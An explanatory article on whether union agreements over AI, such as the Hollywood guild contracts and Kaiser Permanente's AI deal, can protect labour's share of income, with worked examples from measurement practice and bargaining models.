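# Can collective bargaining over AI protect labour's share of income?

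## What is the labour share, and how could an AI agreement affect it?

The labour share is the share of value added that goes to workers as wages and benefits in a firm, an industry or a country. Value added is the value of what a firm or industry produces minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. A furniture maker that sells tables for 250 and spends 150 on timber, electricity and haulage has a value added of 100. If it spends 60 on wages and benefits, its labour share is 60%. The other 40 covers profit, interest, some taxes and the replacement of worn-out machines.

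Economists long treated the national labour share as nearly constant. Keynes noted its stability in 1939, and some economists built theories of growth to account for it. *Estimating the U.S. labor share* (Giandrea and Sprague, 2017) describes how the share then began to fall in the United States and many other rich countries late in the twentieth century. The US share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026).

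Unions in film, television, health care and education now negotiate with employers over artificial intelligence. An AI agreement is a collective agreement, or a clause in one, that sets conditions on an employer's use of AI. The labour share is labour's share of income, which is rather different from employment or wages. Whether an AI agreement can keep the share from falling depends partly on this difference.

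### Measuring the share

The labour share is total pay divided by value added, or equivalently hourly pay divided by value added per hour. It therefore falls whenever value added per hour grows faster than hourly pay, even if both are rising. In the United States, real hourly pay began to lag behind productivity in the 1970s, and the gap kept widening. Until about 2000, virtually all of the gap came from using different price indices for output and pay. But Giandrea and Sprague attribute a little over half of the widening in the following 15 years to the falling labour share.

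The labour share includes more than wages. The ILO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), which sets out the UN labour agency's definition for international comparisons, counts wages and salaries, in cash or in kind, and employers' social insurance contributions. FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), a BLS series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, also counts employers' contributions to benefit plans. If a union accepts a smaller wage rise in return for a better pension, and the employer's total cost is the same, the trade doesn't reduce the labour share, even though wages are lower than they would have been.

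The income of self-employed people is harder to classify. A plumber who owns a van and a workshop has a single income that is partly pay for hours worked and partly a return on the money in the business, a mixture that Mullin (2019) describes in *Three Measures of Labor's Share*. Statisticians have to split it by assumption. They usually assume that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay for their work as employees, as do both BLS and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Suppose employees receive 50 out of a national income of 100 and work 80 of every 100 hours. Multiplying 50 by 100/80 gives a total labour income of 62.5, so the labour share is 62.5%, compared with 50% if only employees are counted.

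This rule can produce large errors. Giandrea and Sprague show that for 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987 it assigned American proprietors more labour income than their entire income, which implies a negative return on their capital. They also cite an estimate by Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin that about a third of the measured US decline came from the rule. More detailed methods give different results. *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates* assigns the self-employed the average earnings of employees of the same sex, age group, industry and education, which raises the US share by 2.5 percentage points. Giandrea and Jay Stewart matched by occupation, which changed the share by only 0.27 of a percentage point on average. A change of a point or two in a national labour share may therefore be partly due to the method used. The choice of method affects comparisons between countries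 even more, because self-employment is more common in poorer ones, so the ILO estimates the labour income of the self-employed from household surveys.

The same problem arises within a single firm, where the labour share depends on who is on the payroll. Suppose a firm with value added of 100 and a payroll of 60 replaces an employed illustrator who costs 10 with a freelancer who charges 10 for the same drawings. The freelancer's fee is a bought-in service, so value added drops to 90 and payroll to 50. The firm's labour share falls from 60% to 56%, although its owners gain nothing. National statisticians still count most of the fee as labour income through their estimate for the self-employed. If the firm spends the 10 on an AI subscription instead, its accounts look the same, but the money becomes revenue for the AI supplier, and how much of it reaches workers depends on the supplier's payroll.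 A union that watches only its own employer's labour share could miss the difference between the two cases.

The labour share also combines the pay of all employees, from chief executives to cleaners, so an agreement can move pay from one group to another without changing the total. The measure means little for government and nonprofit bodies, because statisticians estimate their output largely from staff pay, which pushes the share towards 100%. BLS therefore leaves them out of its main series. Public universities are among the employers that have accepted limits on AI, and jobs and pay are about all that anyone can track there.

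The labour share also varies widely between industries. According to Giandrea and Sprague, employees' compensation in 2014 was 74% of value added in US professional and business services, 34% in nondurable manufacturing and 23% in finance, insurance and real estate. A country's labour share can therefore fall because output moves towards industries with lower labour shares, even if nothing changes at any employer. In the United States between 1997 and 2014, however, changes within industries contributed about four times as much to the decline as shifts between them. Changes within industries are the ones that bargaining with employers might, in principle, influence.

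### Collective bargaining, density and coverage

In collective bargaining, one or more employers or their organisations negotiate with one or more workers' organisations over working conditions, terms of employment and relations between the two sides. This definition comes from ILO Convention 154, and the OECD (2021) also uses it. Bargaining normally ends in a collective agreement, a written document that binds both sides for a set period. An agreement may cover one company or a whole sector, such as metalworking or chemicals, and in some countries the authorities extend sectoral agreements to firms that never signed them.

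Workers bargain together to gain bargaining power, the ability to win more than each would get alone. Researchers can't observe this power directly, so they usually use strikes, union density or bargaining coverage as proxies. Union density is the percentage of employees who belong to a union. According to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*, it halved across the OECD from 30% in 1985 to 15% in 2023/24, and ranges from 4.7% in Colombia to 90% in Iceland.

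Bargaining coverage is the percentage of employees whose pay or conditions are set by a collective agreement, whether or not they are union members. It fell from 47% to 33.6% over the same period. These averages leave out employees who have no right to bargain, such as police officers in some countries. Coverage exceeds density in every OECD country except Greece and Mexico, mostly because employers who sign an agreement generally apply it to all their staff. High coverage doesn't prove that unions are strong, because it may include employees whose agreement has expired but still applies by law, or whose union is too weak to win much in the next round.

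Both measures fell furthest in Central and Eastern Europe, where union membership collapsed after central planning ended and has lately settled at around 10%. These countries are among the transition economies, the countries of Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union that moved from central planning to markets after 1989. The IMF's *Transition Economies* (2000) lists 25 of them, plus four in Asia, including China, that are not counted here. Within a few years, their governments freed prices and trade, fought very high inflation, privatised state enterprises and rewrote much of their law. Meanwhile, measured output fell by an average of 40% before it recovered.

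### Jobs, pay and the share

An AI agreement may protect jobs, pay or the labour share, and protecting one does not guarantee the others. Job protection is the easiest to recognise. A 2026 memorandum at Eastern Illinois University, included in the American Federation of Teachers' AI toolkit (AFT, 2026), bars the university from eliminating union-represented positions through layoffs as a direct result of generative AI. Pay protection keeps wages and benefits from falling, or raises them by an agreed amount. The film and television contracts that American performers ratified in June 2026 combine pay protection with limits on AI, according to the union's own account, SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Other agreements give workers a say without guaranteeing an outcome. The health care provider Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health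 Care Unions agreed to bring workers' views into decisions about AI, and MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* (2026) presents this as a model.

Protecting the labour share is a more demanding aim, because total pay must grow as fast as value added. A hypothetical firm shows how far this aim can diverge from the other two. The firm starts with value added of 100 and a payroll of 60, then adopts AI, with one of two results.

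| | Value added | Payroll | Left for owners and other costs | Labour share | Payroll needed for a 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60 |
| AI raises output, payroll unchanged | 130 | 60 | 70 | 46% | 78 |
| AI raises output a little, payroll cut | 110 | 50 | 60 | 45% | 66 |

With value added at 130 and payroll still at 60, the labour share has fallen by 14 percentage points, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. This could happen even if the employer fully complied with a ban on layoffs and a guarantee of existing wages. To restore the labour share, payroll would have to rise by 30%, as value added did.

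With value added at 110 and payroll at 50, the share is almost the same but the workers' position is much worse. Restoring the share to 60% would take a payroll of 66, a rise of 32%. Suppose the payroll fell because a sixth of the staff left. Rehiring them all at their old pay would bring the payroll back only to 60 and the share to 55%, so a clause that saved every job would have prevented somewhat more than half of the fall in the share. The effect would also depend heavily on the clause's wording. Under a clause like the Eastern Illinois one, an employer could still shrink its payroll by not replacing people who retire, since that involves no layoff.

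The labour share alone is a poor guide to workers' welfare. If the union had kept AI out, value added would have stayed at 100, payroll at 60 and the share at 60%, but workers would have earned no more than in the case where the share fell to 46%. An agreement that let AI in and raised payroll by a tenth, to 66, would have left them better off, even though the share would have fallen to 51%. The example also assumes that the firm keeps the gains from AI. If its rivals adopt the same software and competition drives prices down, customers get much of the benefit, value added in money terms may hardly rise, and the share could stay near 60% without any agreement.

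In Ontario, public sector unions took AI proposals into contract talks in 2026, and an arbitration ruling revealed resistance from employers, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). Agreements that restrict AI are nevertheless spreading, even to small workplaces. A contract covering seven union members at a Washington bookshop lets AI enhance their work but not replace it, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026). But Petreski and Tanevski (2023), in *'Bargain your share'*, found that stronger bargaining power generally goes with a higher labour share, but with a lower one in transition economies. They suggest that automation and looser labour markets there deferred the gains. If they are right, workers could bargain successfully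 over AI and still wait a long time for a larger share of what their firms produce.

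## What do union agreements on AI require of employers?

Most AI agreements require employers to tell the union about a use of AI, to get a worker's consent to it, or to pay for it as if a person had done the work. Few forbid employers to replace people, and hardly any give workers a share of the income from AI. The most detailed terms are in the contracts of the three Hollywood unions for writers, actors and directors. Each union negotiates separately with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios. All three won their first AI terms in 2023, when strikes by writers and actors shut down the industry for a combined 191 days, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. They renewed and extended those terms in 2026, in contracts that last four years instead of the usual three.

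### Writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) put its basic rules on AI in its 2023 Minimum Basic Agreement, which governs film and television writing. The rules say that AI can't be an author. AI-generated text does not count as "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, outlines and similar work. Nor does it count as "source material", the term for a novel or article that a script adapts. These definitions affect pay and credit because a writer earns less for a rewrite than for a new script, and usually receives a lesser credit for adapting existing material than for an original. The rules prevent a studio from generating a draft with a chatbot, hiring a writer to repair it and paying only for a rewrite. The writer gets the pay and credit of a first author instead.

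The 2023 contract also requires a studio to disclose whether any material it gives a writer came from AI. The studio can't require the writer to use AI, but the writer may use it with the studio's consent. None of these rules sets how many writers a studio hires, and staffing rules unrelated to AI may do more for employment. According to the WGA's summary of the 2026 contract, more streaming and pay television series will have to employ two writers besides the showrunner during production from 2027.

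In 2026 the guild kept all its earlier protections and added a rule on training data, the material from which an AI system learns. A studio must now notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then request a discussion of the licence, including any payment to writers, but the rule does not guarantee payment or set a fee or percentage. The employment law firm Jackson Lewis describes the duty to notify more narrowly, as covering licences to third parties for a "public-facing commercially available" system. On that reading, a studio could train a private tool on its own scripts without giving notice, although it must still discuss its use of AI with the guild.

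Writers' pay rises under the contract do not depend on how much AI saves the studios. Most minimum rates go up by 1.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the next three, or 10.9% in total. The studios will also put a projected $280 million of new money into the health fund.

### Actors and their digital replicas

In 2023, the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, focused on digital replicas, which are AI-generated copies of a particular performer's voice or likeness. The union set out the rules for these replicas in its *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), which it sent to members after a 118-day strike.

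A producer who wants to scan an actor for a replica must give 48 hours' notice and obtain clear consent, which the actor signs or initials separately. The scan counts as work, and if the actor isn't otherwise working for the producer that day, the producer normally owes a day's pay. The producer also needs the actor's consent to use the replica, with a reasonably specific description of the intended use. This second consent isn't required if the footage remains substantially as performed or scripted.

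The producer estimates how many production days the actor would have needed to perform the replica's scenes in person, and pays the actor's daily rate for each. If an actor on $2,000 a day would have needed three days, the producer pays $6,000. The actor can also receive residuals, the payments performers get when a film or programme is shown again or moves to another outlet. The producer owes nothing extra for a scene if the actor also performed in it in person, or if the actor's existing contract would have covered the days. To reuse the replica in another film, the producer must get separate consent and negotiate pay of at least the union's daily minimum.

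The 2026 contract closes several gaps in these rules, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The new terms also cover replicas that producers can now build from ordinary footage, without scanning anyone. The 2023 rules left pay open to negotiation if the producer had not made the replica, for example if the actor already owned one. The daily minimum and residuals now apply in those cases too. For films going into production from July 2027, producers will also need the actor's consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language.

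Another addition bars producers from using an actor's replica during a strike when they would need consent and the actor could refuse to work. This protects the union's bargaining power, because a studio that could continue production with replicas would have less reason to settle.

These clauses keep AI from undercutting a performer's wage, but they base the payment on days of work and existing rates, not on what the studio gains. If a replica saves three days on set, the actor is still paid for those days, while the studio keeps what it saves on crew, locations and equipment, part of which would have been other people's wages.

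### Synthetic performers and the "Tilly tax"

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated performer that is not a copy of a particular person, so a producer usually needs nobody's consent to use one. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement required producers only to notify the union before using one in a human role that a union member would otherwise have filled, and to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The words "if any" meant that the producer might pay nothing.

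The issue became more pressing in 2025, when an AI-generated actress called Tilly Norwood drew wide publicity. While SAG-AFTRA was negotiating its next contract, its executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told a labour summit that collective bargaining had been the fastest and most effective way to regulate AI (Fortune, 2026). The "Tilly tax" proposal attracted the most attention. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, a production that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a compensation fund what it would otherwise have paid a union member for the role. It would have saved nothing on the performer's fee and would still have had to pay for the software.

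Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not accept the payment because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios have long been reluctant to agree terms for technology that has no established pattern of use, which contributed to the deadlock over AI in 2023. They have a point, since a rate set before anyone knows what a technology costs or does could be badly wrong. But the contract runs until June 2030, so if synthetic performers become common before then, the union will next bargain over the rate after studios have built their budgets around them.

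The two sides agreed on a value test instead of the tax. Producers accept a principle strongly favouring human performance, and they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that it adds this value even compared with a digital replica of an actor. A producer who wants to use one has to notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. If the producer violates these terms, the union can take the dispute to a neutral arbitrator for a ruling and seek damages that may exceed what a human performer would have earned.

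The comparison with replicas is the most demanding part of the test. Crabtree-Ireland argues that replicas and synthetic performers can do almost the same things. A producer who wanted a synthetic performer because a stunt was too dangerous would therefore have to explain why a replica of a consenting, paid actor wouldn't work.

Other parts of the test are much looser. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes that the two sides did not define "significant additional value". An arbitrator might therefore have to decide whether a smaller budget, for example, counts as value to the film. The words "do not intend" describe producers' present plans, which can change. To collect damages, the union might first have to persuade an arbitrator that departing from a stated intention is a violation.

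Crabtree-Ireland thinks the uncertainty will deter studios, because using a synthetic performer is a risk if they can't predict the ruling. He also expects negotiation and arbitration to take about a month, which a production would have to fit into its schedule. How much this deters studios depends on how often the union would win and how much an arbitrator would award. Suppose an actor would cost 100 and a synthetic performer costs 20. Under the Tilly tax, the synthetic performer would cost 120 and save the producer nothing. Under the value test, leaving aside legal costs and delay, the producer saves 80 unless the union wins damages. If the award equals the actor's pay of 100, the union would have to win four cases in five to wipe out the average saving. If the award is 200, it would have to win two in five.

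Advertisers had already accepted something close to a Tilly tax. SAG-AFTRA members ratified a separate contract for commercials in May 2025, a year before the film and television deal. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025) summarises it from the advertisers' side. If a commercial combines a synthetic performer with at least one human in a principal on-camera role, the producer must pay one and a half times the session fee, the basic payment for a day's filming, for the synthetic performer. The producer also owes pension and health contributions on that amount, plus any fees a human would have earned when the commercial ran. If the session fee is $1,000, the producer pays $1,500 for the synthetic performer, plus about $299 in contributions at the 19.95% rate for participating advertisers. A human's session fee and contributions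 would total about $1,200.

For commercials with no human performers, the producer and the union need only negotiate in good faith over a contribution to the pension and health plans, "if any". An advertiser that replaces one of two actors therefore owes a fixed charge, but it might owe nothing if it replaces both. SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025) tells members that the deal removed the economic advantages of synthetic performers. That is a fair description of mixed casts, at least on fees, but the contract doesn't guarantee it for fully synthetic ones.

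The commercials contract is also stricter on training. Advertisers can't use performers' data to train AI without the union's consent, so the union can refuse or demand payment as a condition. Under the 2026 film and television contract, a studio that sells an unaffiliated company a licence to train a public AI system only has to notify the union and, if asked, discuss the licence and any payment.

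### Directors

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) has the closest thing in Hollywood to a ban on replacing workers with AI. Its 2023 terms, renewed in 2026, require that a person continue to perform its members' work and bar studios from delegating that work to generative AI (DGA, 2026). The new contract gives directors control over any AI-generated footage in their projects. The guild's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) sums up this change as "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer. When negotiating a director's employment, a studio must also disclose whether and how the project will use AI. The Miami Herald reported that employers will fund a programme to improve directors' AI skills and must notify the guild if they license a director's work to train a generative system.

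The rule that a person must do the work protects the director's job on each film a studio makes under the contract, but it doesn't affect how many films get made. The guild had few ways to raise that number through bargaining, so it settled for a promise that senior studio executives would lobby for a federal tax credit for film and television.

The studios also refused to share revenue from public-facing generative AI models. According to TheWrap's sources, they argued that they had not yet earned tangible income from licensing to AI companies. They applied the same reasoning to the Tilly tax. A planned venture between Disney and OpenAI had collapsed earlier in 2026, when OpenAI shut down its video software, Sora. If licensing does become profitable before the contracts expire in 2030, the unions will hear about the licences that their notice clauses cover and can ask for a share, but the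 studios will not have to give them one.

### Kaiser Permanente and other employers

Kaiser Permanente employs more than 240,000 people, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them. Seventeen representatives from each side worked out an AI agreement between May and August 2025. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed most of the talks and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*.

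*AI and Technology* (2025), a text approved by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, commits Kaiser to incorporating employees' input into its decisions on AI. It lists stages at which this "may" happen, from identifying a problem to evaluating the results. A task force of five labour and five management members will discuss technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets and make recommendations. Its agenda can include the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline workers and managers will suggest uses for AI in their own departments. Kaiser's firmest duty is to inform the union, in line with local practice, of any new AI for monitoring productivity or performance. Disputes over this go through the procedures in local contracts.

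The two sides disagreed most over how early workers should be involved. Union representatives wanted a say from the "inception" of a project, when managers first define a problem and consider possible solutions. Managers doubted that this was practical, and one warned that the word would lead to grievances because it was hard to define. The final text doesn't use the word. When asked for a full inventory of Kaiser's AI tools, managers said that one might not be feasible.

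Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark but conclude that its statement of values sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. Their criticism is more credible than their praise, because the agreement partly follows a plan for involving workers in AI decisions that Kochan had presented to both sides before the talks began.

An older contract, the Employment and Income Security Agreement, protects workers against layoffs during restructuring or technological change. It dates from the early years of a partnership that began in 1997, and was already in force when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records. The AI group spent little time on job security because this agreement already covered it.

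Kaiser and the unions negotiated pay separately, and much less amicably. After a five-day strike in October 2025 and a four-week strike by one union early in 2026, the unions accepted a 21.5% rise over four years, which Kaiser had first offered in October. The AI terms became an addendum to each local contract, and Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced in April that workers had ratified 52 of these contracts.

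Kaiser shares some savings with its workforce through a joint task force on affordability, which looks for cost reductions that help meet certain targets. Workers receive bonuses when the targets are met. The AI group considered assigning AI to this task force but decided that technology issues would get too little attention there. Kochan and colleagues worried that treating AI as a way to save money would encourage tools that displace workers. As a result, the AI agreement invites frontline workers to help find efficiencies but has no formula of its own for sharing the gains.

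Some much smaller agreements bar displacement more directly. The Washington bookshop's does so most plainly, by banning the replacement of members' work with AI. The Eastern Illinois University memorandum covers only layoffs that AI directly causes, so the union and the university could disagree about whether AI or something else, such as a budget shortfall, caused a layoff. Kaiser's older agreement partly avoids this problem because it covers restructuring as well as technology.

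### What each type of clause protects

In the table, a clause protects jobs if it helps keep people in work, and protects pay if it sets or supports what they earn. A clause gives workers a claim on AI income only if the payments they receive rise with what AI earns or saves the employer.

| Type of clause | Examples | Jobs | Pay | Claim on AI income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on displacement | Washington bookshop; Eastern Illinois University (layoffs only); directors' work must be done by a person | Yes, within the limits of the wording | Only by keeping people employed | No |
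| Consent and pay | Actors' digital replicas | Partly: actors can refuse many uses, and the employer saves little on their wages | Yes, broadly at the rate for performing in person | No, except through residuals that depend on a film's revenue |
| Notice and discussion | Kaiser's task force and its notice of monitoring tools | No guarantee | No | No |
| Value test with arbitration | Synthetic performers in film and television | Indirectly, through delay and the risk of damages | Only if the union wins damages | No |
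| Training licence | Notice to writers, actors and directors; union consent in commercials | No | No guaranteed payment | A right to ask for one; in commercials, a veto that the union could exchange for payment |
| Levy | Commercials with at least one human performer; the "Tilly tax", which film and television studios refused | Indirectly, by removing the saving on fees | Yes, through contributions to pension and health plans | Partly: the charge rises with the use of synthetic performers, not with the profit from them |

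## When does stronger bargaining raise the labour share in theory?

A union that wins a pay rise doesn't necessarily win a larger share of income, because the employer can respond by using less labour. How far the employer can do this depends on what the agreement covers. Most contracts set pay and leave the employer to decide how many people to hire. Some also cover staffing, as with the Writers Guild's rule on hiring two writers besides the showrunner. An AI agreement may also cover the choice of technology. Stronger bargaining affects the labour share differently in each case.

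### Bargaining over wages

In the right-to-manage model, the union and the firm negotiate the wage, and the firm then chooses how much labour to employ to maximise its profit. The labour share equals the wage multiplied by the labour used per unit of output. A higher wage raises the share directly, but it also leads the firm to use less labour per unit of output, which lowers the share.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms replace labour with capital when wages rise. If σ is constant, a 1% wage rise cuts labour per unit of output by about σ%, so labour per unit of output is proportional to w^(−σ), where w is the wage measured in units of the firm's product. The labour share is w times labour per unit of output, so it is proportional to w^(1−σ). The table applies this formula to a 10% wage rise at a firm whose labour share starts at 60%.

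| σ | Labour per unit of output | Change in the labour share | New labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.7% | +4.9% | 62.9% |
| 1 | −9.1% | none | 60% |
| 1.25 | −11.2% | −2.4% | 58.6% |

If σ is above one, a strong union can therefore reduce the labour share by raising wages, even though the workers who keep their jobs earn 10% more.

Bentolila and Saint-Paul (2003), in *Explaining Movements in the Labor Share*, express the same relationship as a curve, which they call the share-capital schedule. It links the labour share to the capital-output ratio, which is the capital stock divided by annual output. They assume that doubling both labour and capital doubles output, that technical progress only makes labour more efficient, and that firms pay workers their marginal product, the extra output from the last worker hired. Each capital-output ratio then corresponds to a single labour share.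 If σ is constant, the curve is

s = 1 − (Ak)^((σ−1)/σ)

where s is the labour share, k is the capital-output ratio and A is the efficiency of capital. A wage push leads firms to use more capital per unit of output, so k rises and the economy moves along the curve. The curve slopes upwards if σ is below one and downwards if it is above one.

In a 1999 working-paper version of their study, Bentolila and Saint-Paul estimated how the labour share varied with the capital-output ratio in 14 industries across 14 OECD countries between 1973 and 1993. The labour share rose with the ratio in 11 of the industries. This suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) was usually below one, which is the favourable case for unions.

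Changes in the efficiency of capital or the price of imported materials shift the whole curve. Market power and other forces that create a gap between the wage and the marginal product move the economy off the curve. If a firm raises its price from marginal cost to 20% above it, a labour share of 60% falls to 50% (60 divided by 1.2) at the same capital-output ratio. A falling labour share therefore does not prove that unions have weakened or that machines have replaced workers.

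### Bargaining over wages and employment

If the two sides also negotiate employment, they can choose the number of workers that makes the sum to be divided as large as possible, and then divide it. This is the efficient bargaining model. A simple version rests on several assumptions:

- The firm's capital is already in place and has no other use.
- The firm can't influence the price of its product.
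- Each worker could earn a given wage, v, elsewhere.
- If the talks fail, the firm produces nothing and the workers take those outside jobs.

Let F be value added and L the number of workers. The rent, the income over which the two sides bargain, is F − vL. It is largest when the last worker hired adds exactly v to value added, which means that v equals the marginal product of labour. The workers receive what they could have earned elsewhere plus a fraction β of the rent:

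total pay = vL + β(F − vL)

Dividing by F gives the labour share. Because v equals the marginal product, vL/F is the elasticity of output with respect to labour, ε, which is the percentage increase in output from a 1% increase in employment. The result is

s = β + (1 − β)ε

Suppose value added is 100, ε is 0.6 and β is 0.2. The workers could have earned 60 elsewhere, so the rent is 40. They receive a fifth of it, or 8, which brings the labour share to 68%. If β rises to 0.3, the labour share rises to 72%. Employment doesn't change, because the choice of L doesn't depend on β. With capital fixed, stronger bargaining raises the labour share whatever the value of σ.

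Much of the rent of 40 may be the return the owners expected when they invested. The formula counts it as rent only because the capital has no other use once installed. Owners who expect workers to claim part of this return may invest less, a problem known as hold-up. Bargaining power can therefore affect employment in this model too, over a longer period.

Bentolila and Saint-Paul write that many economists think right-to-manage describes bargaining well in many countries. They expect national or closely coordinated bargaining to be closer to the efficient model, because a union that represents much of the workforce has reason to care about jobs lost to its wage claims. Hollywood's contracts mostly fit the right-to-manage model, because they set minimum rates while the studios decide how many films to make.

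Petreski and Tanevski use the same framework in their study of transition economies. They hold the capital-output ratio constant when they estimate the effect of bargaining power, which makes their negative result harder to explain. With that ratio constant, bargaining power should have no separate effect under right-to-manage, because it only moves firms along the curve, and should have a positive effect under efficient bargaining. A negative effect would need another cause, such as a change in technology that came with stronger bargaining, or a delay.

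### Bargaining over technology

Automation lowers ε, because extra workers add less to output when machines do more of the work. If β stays at 0.2 and ε falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the labour share falls from 68% to 60%. To restore it through pay alone, the union would have to raise its share of the rent from 0.2 to 0.36. That would be hard when the employer has just become less dependent on the union's members. A clause on AI deployment that kept ε at 0.6 would keep the labour share at 68% without raising β.

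If the firm alone decides employment, raising pay does even less to restore the labour share. Suppose automation has reduced the share from 60% to 50%. With σ at one, no wage rise can return it to 60%. With σ at 0.5, the wage would have to rise by 44%, and the firm would then cut labour per unit of output by a further sixth.

The value of ε depends on which tasks people do. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models production as a set of tasks that firms assign to labour or capital. In a simple version of this model, each task accounts for a fixed share of the value of output, and ε equals the combined share of the tasks people do. If people do 60 of a firm's 100 equally valuable tasks and AI takes over ten of those 60, ε falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

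Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect and conclude that automation always reduces the labour share in value added. They also find that new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines always raise it. Both conclusions follow from the structure of the model, so they don't show how many new tasks AI will create. If all the old tasks remain in use, the firm in the example needs 25 new ones of equal value, all done by people, to restore ε to 0.6, since people would then do 75 of 125 tasks. If each new task replaces one that AI performs, the firm needs only ten.

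The balance between automation and new tasks can affect the labour share more than any plausible pay settlement. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which the labour share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% without new tasks or about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation. The simulation assumes that new tasks are as productive as the automated ones, and its figures illustrate the mechanism rather than forecast its size.

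Wages can rise even while the labour share falls, because automation lowers production costs, which can increase demand for the work that people still do. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models AI in an ageing economy. In the model, better AI lowers the labour share when the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds one, but it still raises wages as long as the elasticity is below a second, higher threshold. Yango places that threshold well above standard estimates of the elasticity.

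An agreement can influence ε by changing the cost of automating a task. A firm that minimises costs gives a task to AI when AI is cheaper than a person. Suppose a person costs 100 for a task and AI costs 70. A charge of 40 for each use of AI would raise AI's cost to 110 and keep the task with the person. A 10% pay rise has the opposite effect, because it makes it worthwhile to automate tasks that AI can do for between 100 and 110. A union that bargains only over pay may therefore lower ε if it succeeds. A duty to notify the union changes neither cost, so by itself it gives the employer no reason to keep a task with a person.

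Keeping AI out can also leave workers with less pay, despite a higher share. In the example where AI reduces the share from 68% to 60%, workers would earn more in total with AI if it raised value added by more than 13%. An agreement that steered the employer towards uses of AI that create new work could avoid this conflict. Kaiser Permanente's teams of frontline workers and managers might find such uses, but their agreement doesn't require them to.

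A union at one firm also can't control what automation does to other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose customers include its own workers. A firm that replaces workers keeps all of the cost saving, but when those workers spend less, every firm in the industry loses sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears a tenth of that loss. Each firm therefore automates more than would maximise the ten firms' combined profits.

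If workers win a severance payment for each automated task, their employer saves less by automating and so automates less. The payment also supports the workers' spending. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that such bargaining reduces excess automation without eliminating it, unless the payment replaces all the spending that displaced workers would otherwise cut. The remaining loss falls on the owners of rival firms, who take no part in the negotiations. The result depends on displaced workers failing to find equally well-paid work, since otherwise little spending would be lost.

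### How early gains can reverse

The formulas so far compare one equilibrium with another. *Jobless growth* (Caballero and Hammour, 1998) studies the transition between them and explains how the labour share can rise after a wage push, then fall below its starting point.

A firm can choose how many workers each machine will need before it builds a factory, but not afterwards. If labour then becomes more expensive, the firm can't easily replace workers or recover its investment, so it pays more and the labour share rises. But each time it replaces old equipment, it can choose a method that needs less labour. Investors also hold back until they can expect the same return as they could get elsewhere. Hiring falls, unemployment rises and workers lose bargaining power, until much of the gain in the labour share is lost.

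France is their main example. Its labour share was about 67% until 1974, rose to a peak of about 72% over the following years and then fell to 62% by the mid-1990s. The capital-output ratio rose from around 2.5 in the early 1970s to 2.8 in the early 1990s, while the American ratio hardly changed. French unemployment was below 2% for years before 1967, stayed near 3% until 1974 and then rose for more than a decade.

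The push began with France's general strike of May 1968. The Grenelle accords that followed raised the minimum wage by 35%. From 1975, employers needed official permission to dismiss workers for economic reasons. After François Mitterrand became president in 1981, the government raised the minimum wage by about 40% in less than two years, added a fifth week of paid holiday and made annual wage negotiations compulsory. The labour share was already falling sharply in the 1980s, before a new government abolished the dismissal rule in 1986. Workers' legal position was still improving when the decline began, so a political turn against labour can't explain why it started.

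Caballero and Hammour also estimated σ. Their values for the whole capital stock were between zero and 0.75, so a wage rise should increase the labour share. Their values for newly installed capital ranged from 2.38 to 6.54, but these are much less certain. No statistics separate new production from old, so they inferred these values by assuming that firms scrap 5% of their capacity and reorganise another 5% each year. When they reversed the two sides of the regression, all the estimates were much smaller, and the largest for new capital was 1.80. At that value, a 10% wage rise would reduce the labour share by 7% once firms had replaced their equipment.

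They then simulated an economy like France's, first with the institutions of the late 1960s and then with those of the early 1990s. The table compares the long-run results when firms must keep their old methods and when they can choose new ones. Pay and output are relative to their growth trends, with the starting level set to 100.

| | Before the push | After, with old methods | After, with new methods |
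|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 69.2% | 71.2% | 63.9% |
| Unemployment | 2.7% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Pay per worker | 100 | 102 | 98 |
| Output | 100 | 89 | 96 |
| Capital-output ratio | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.85 |

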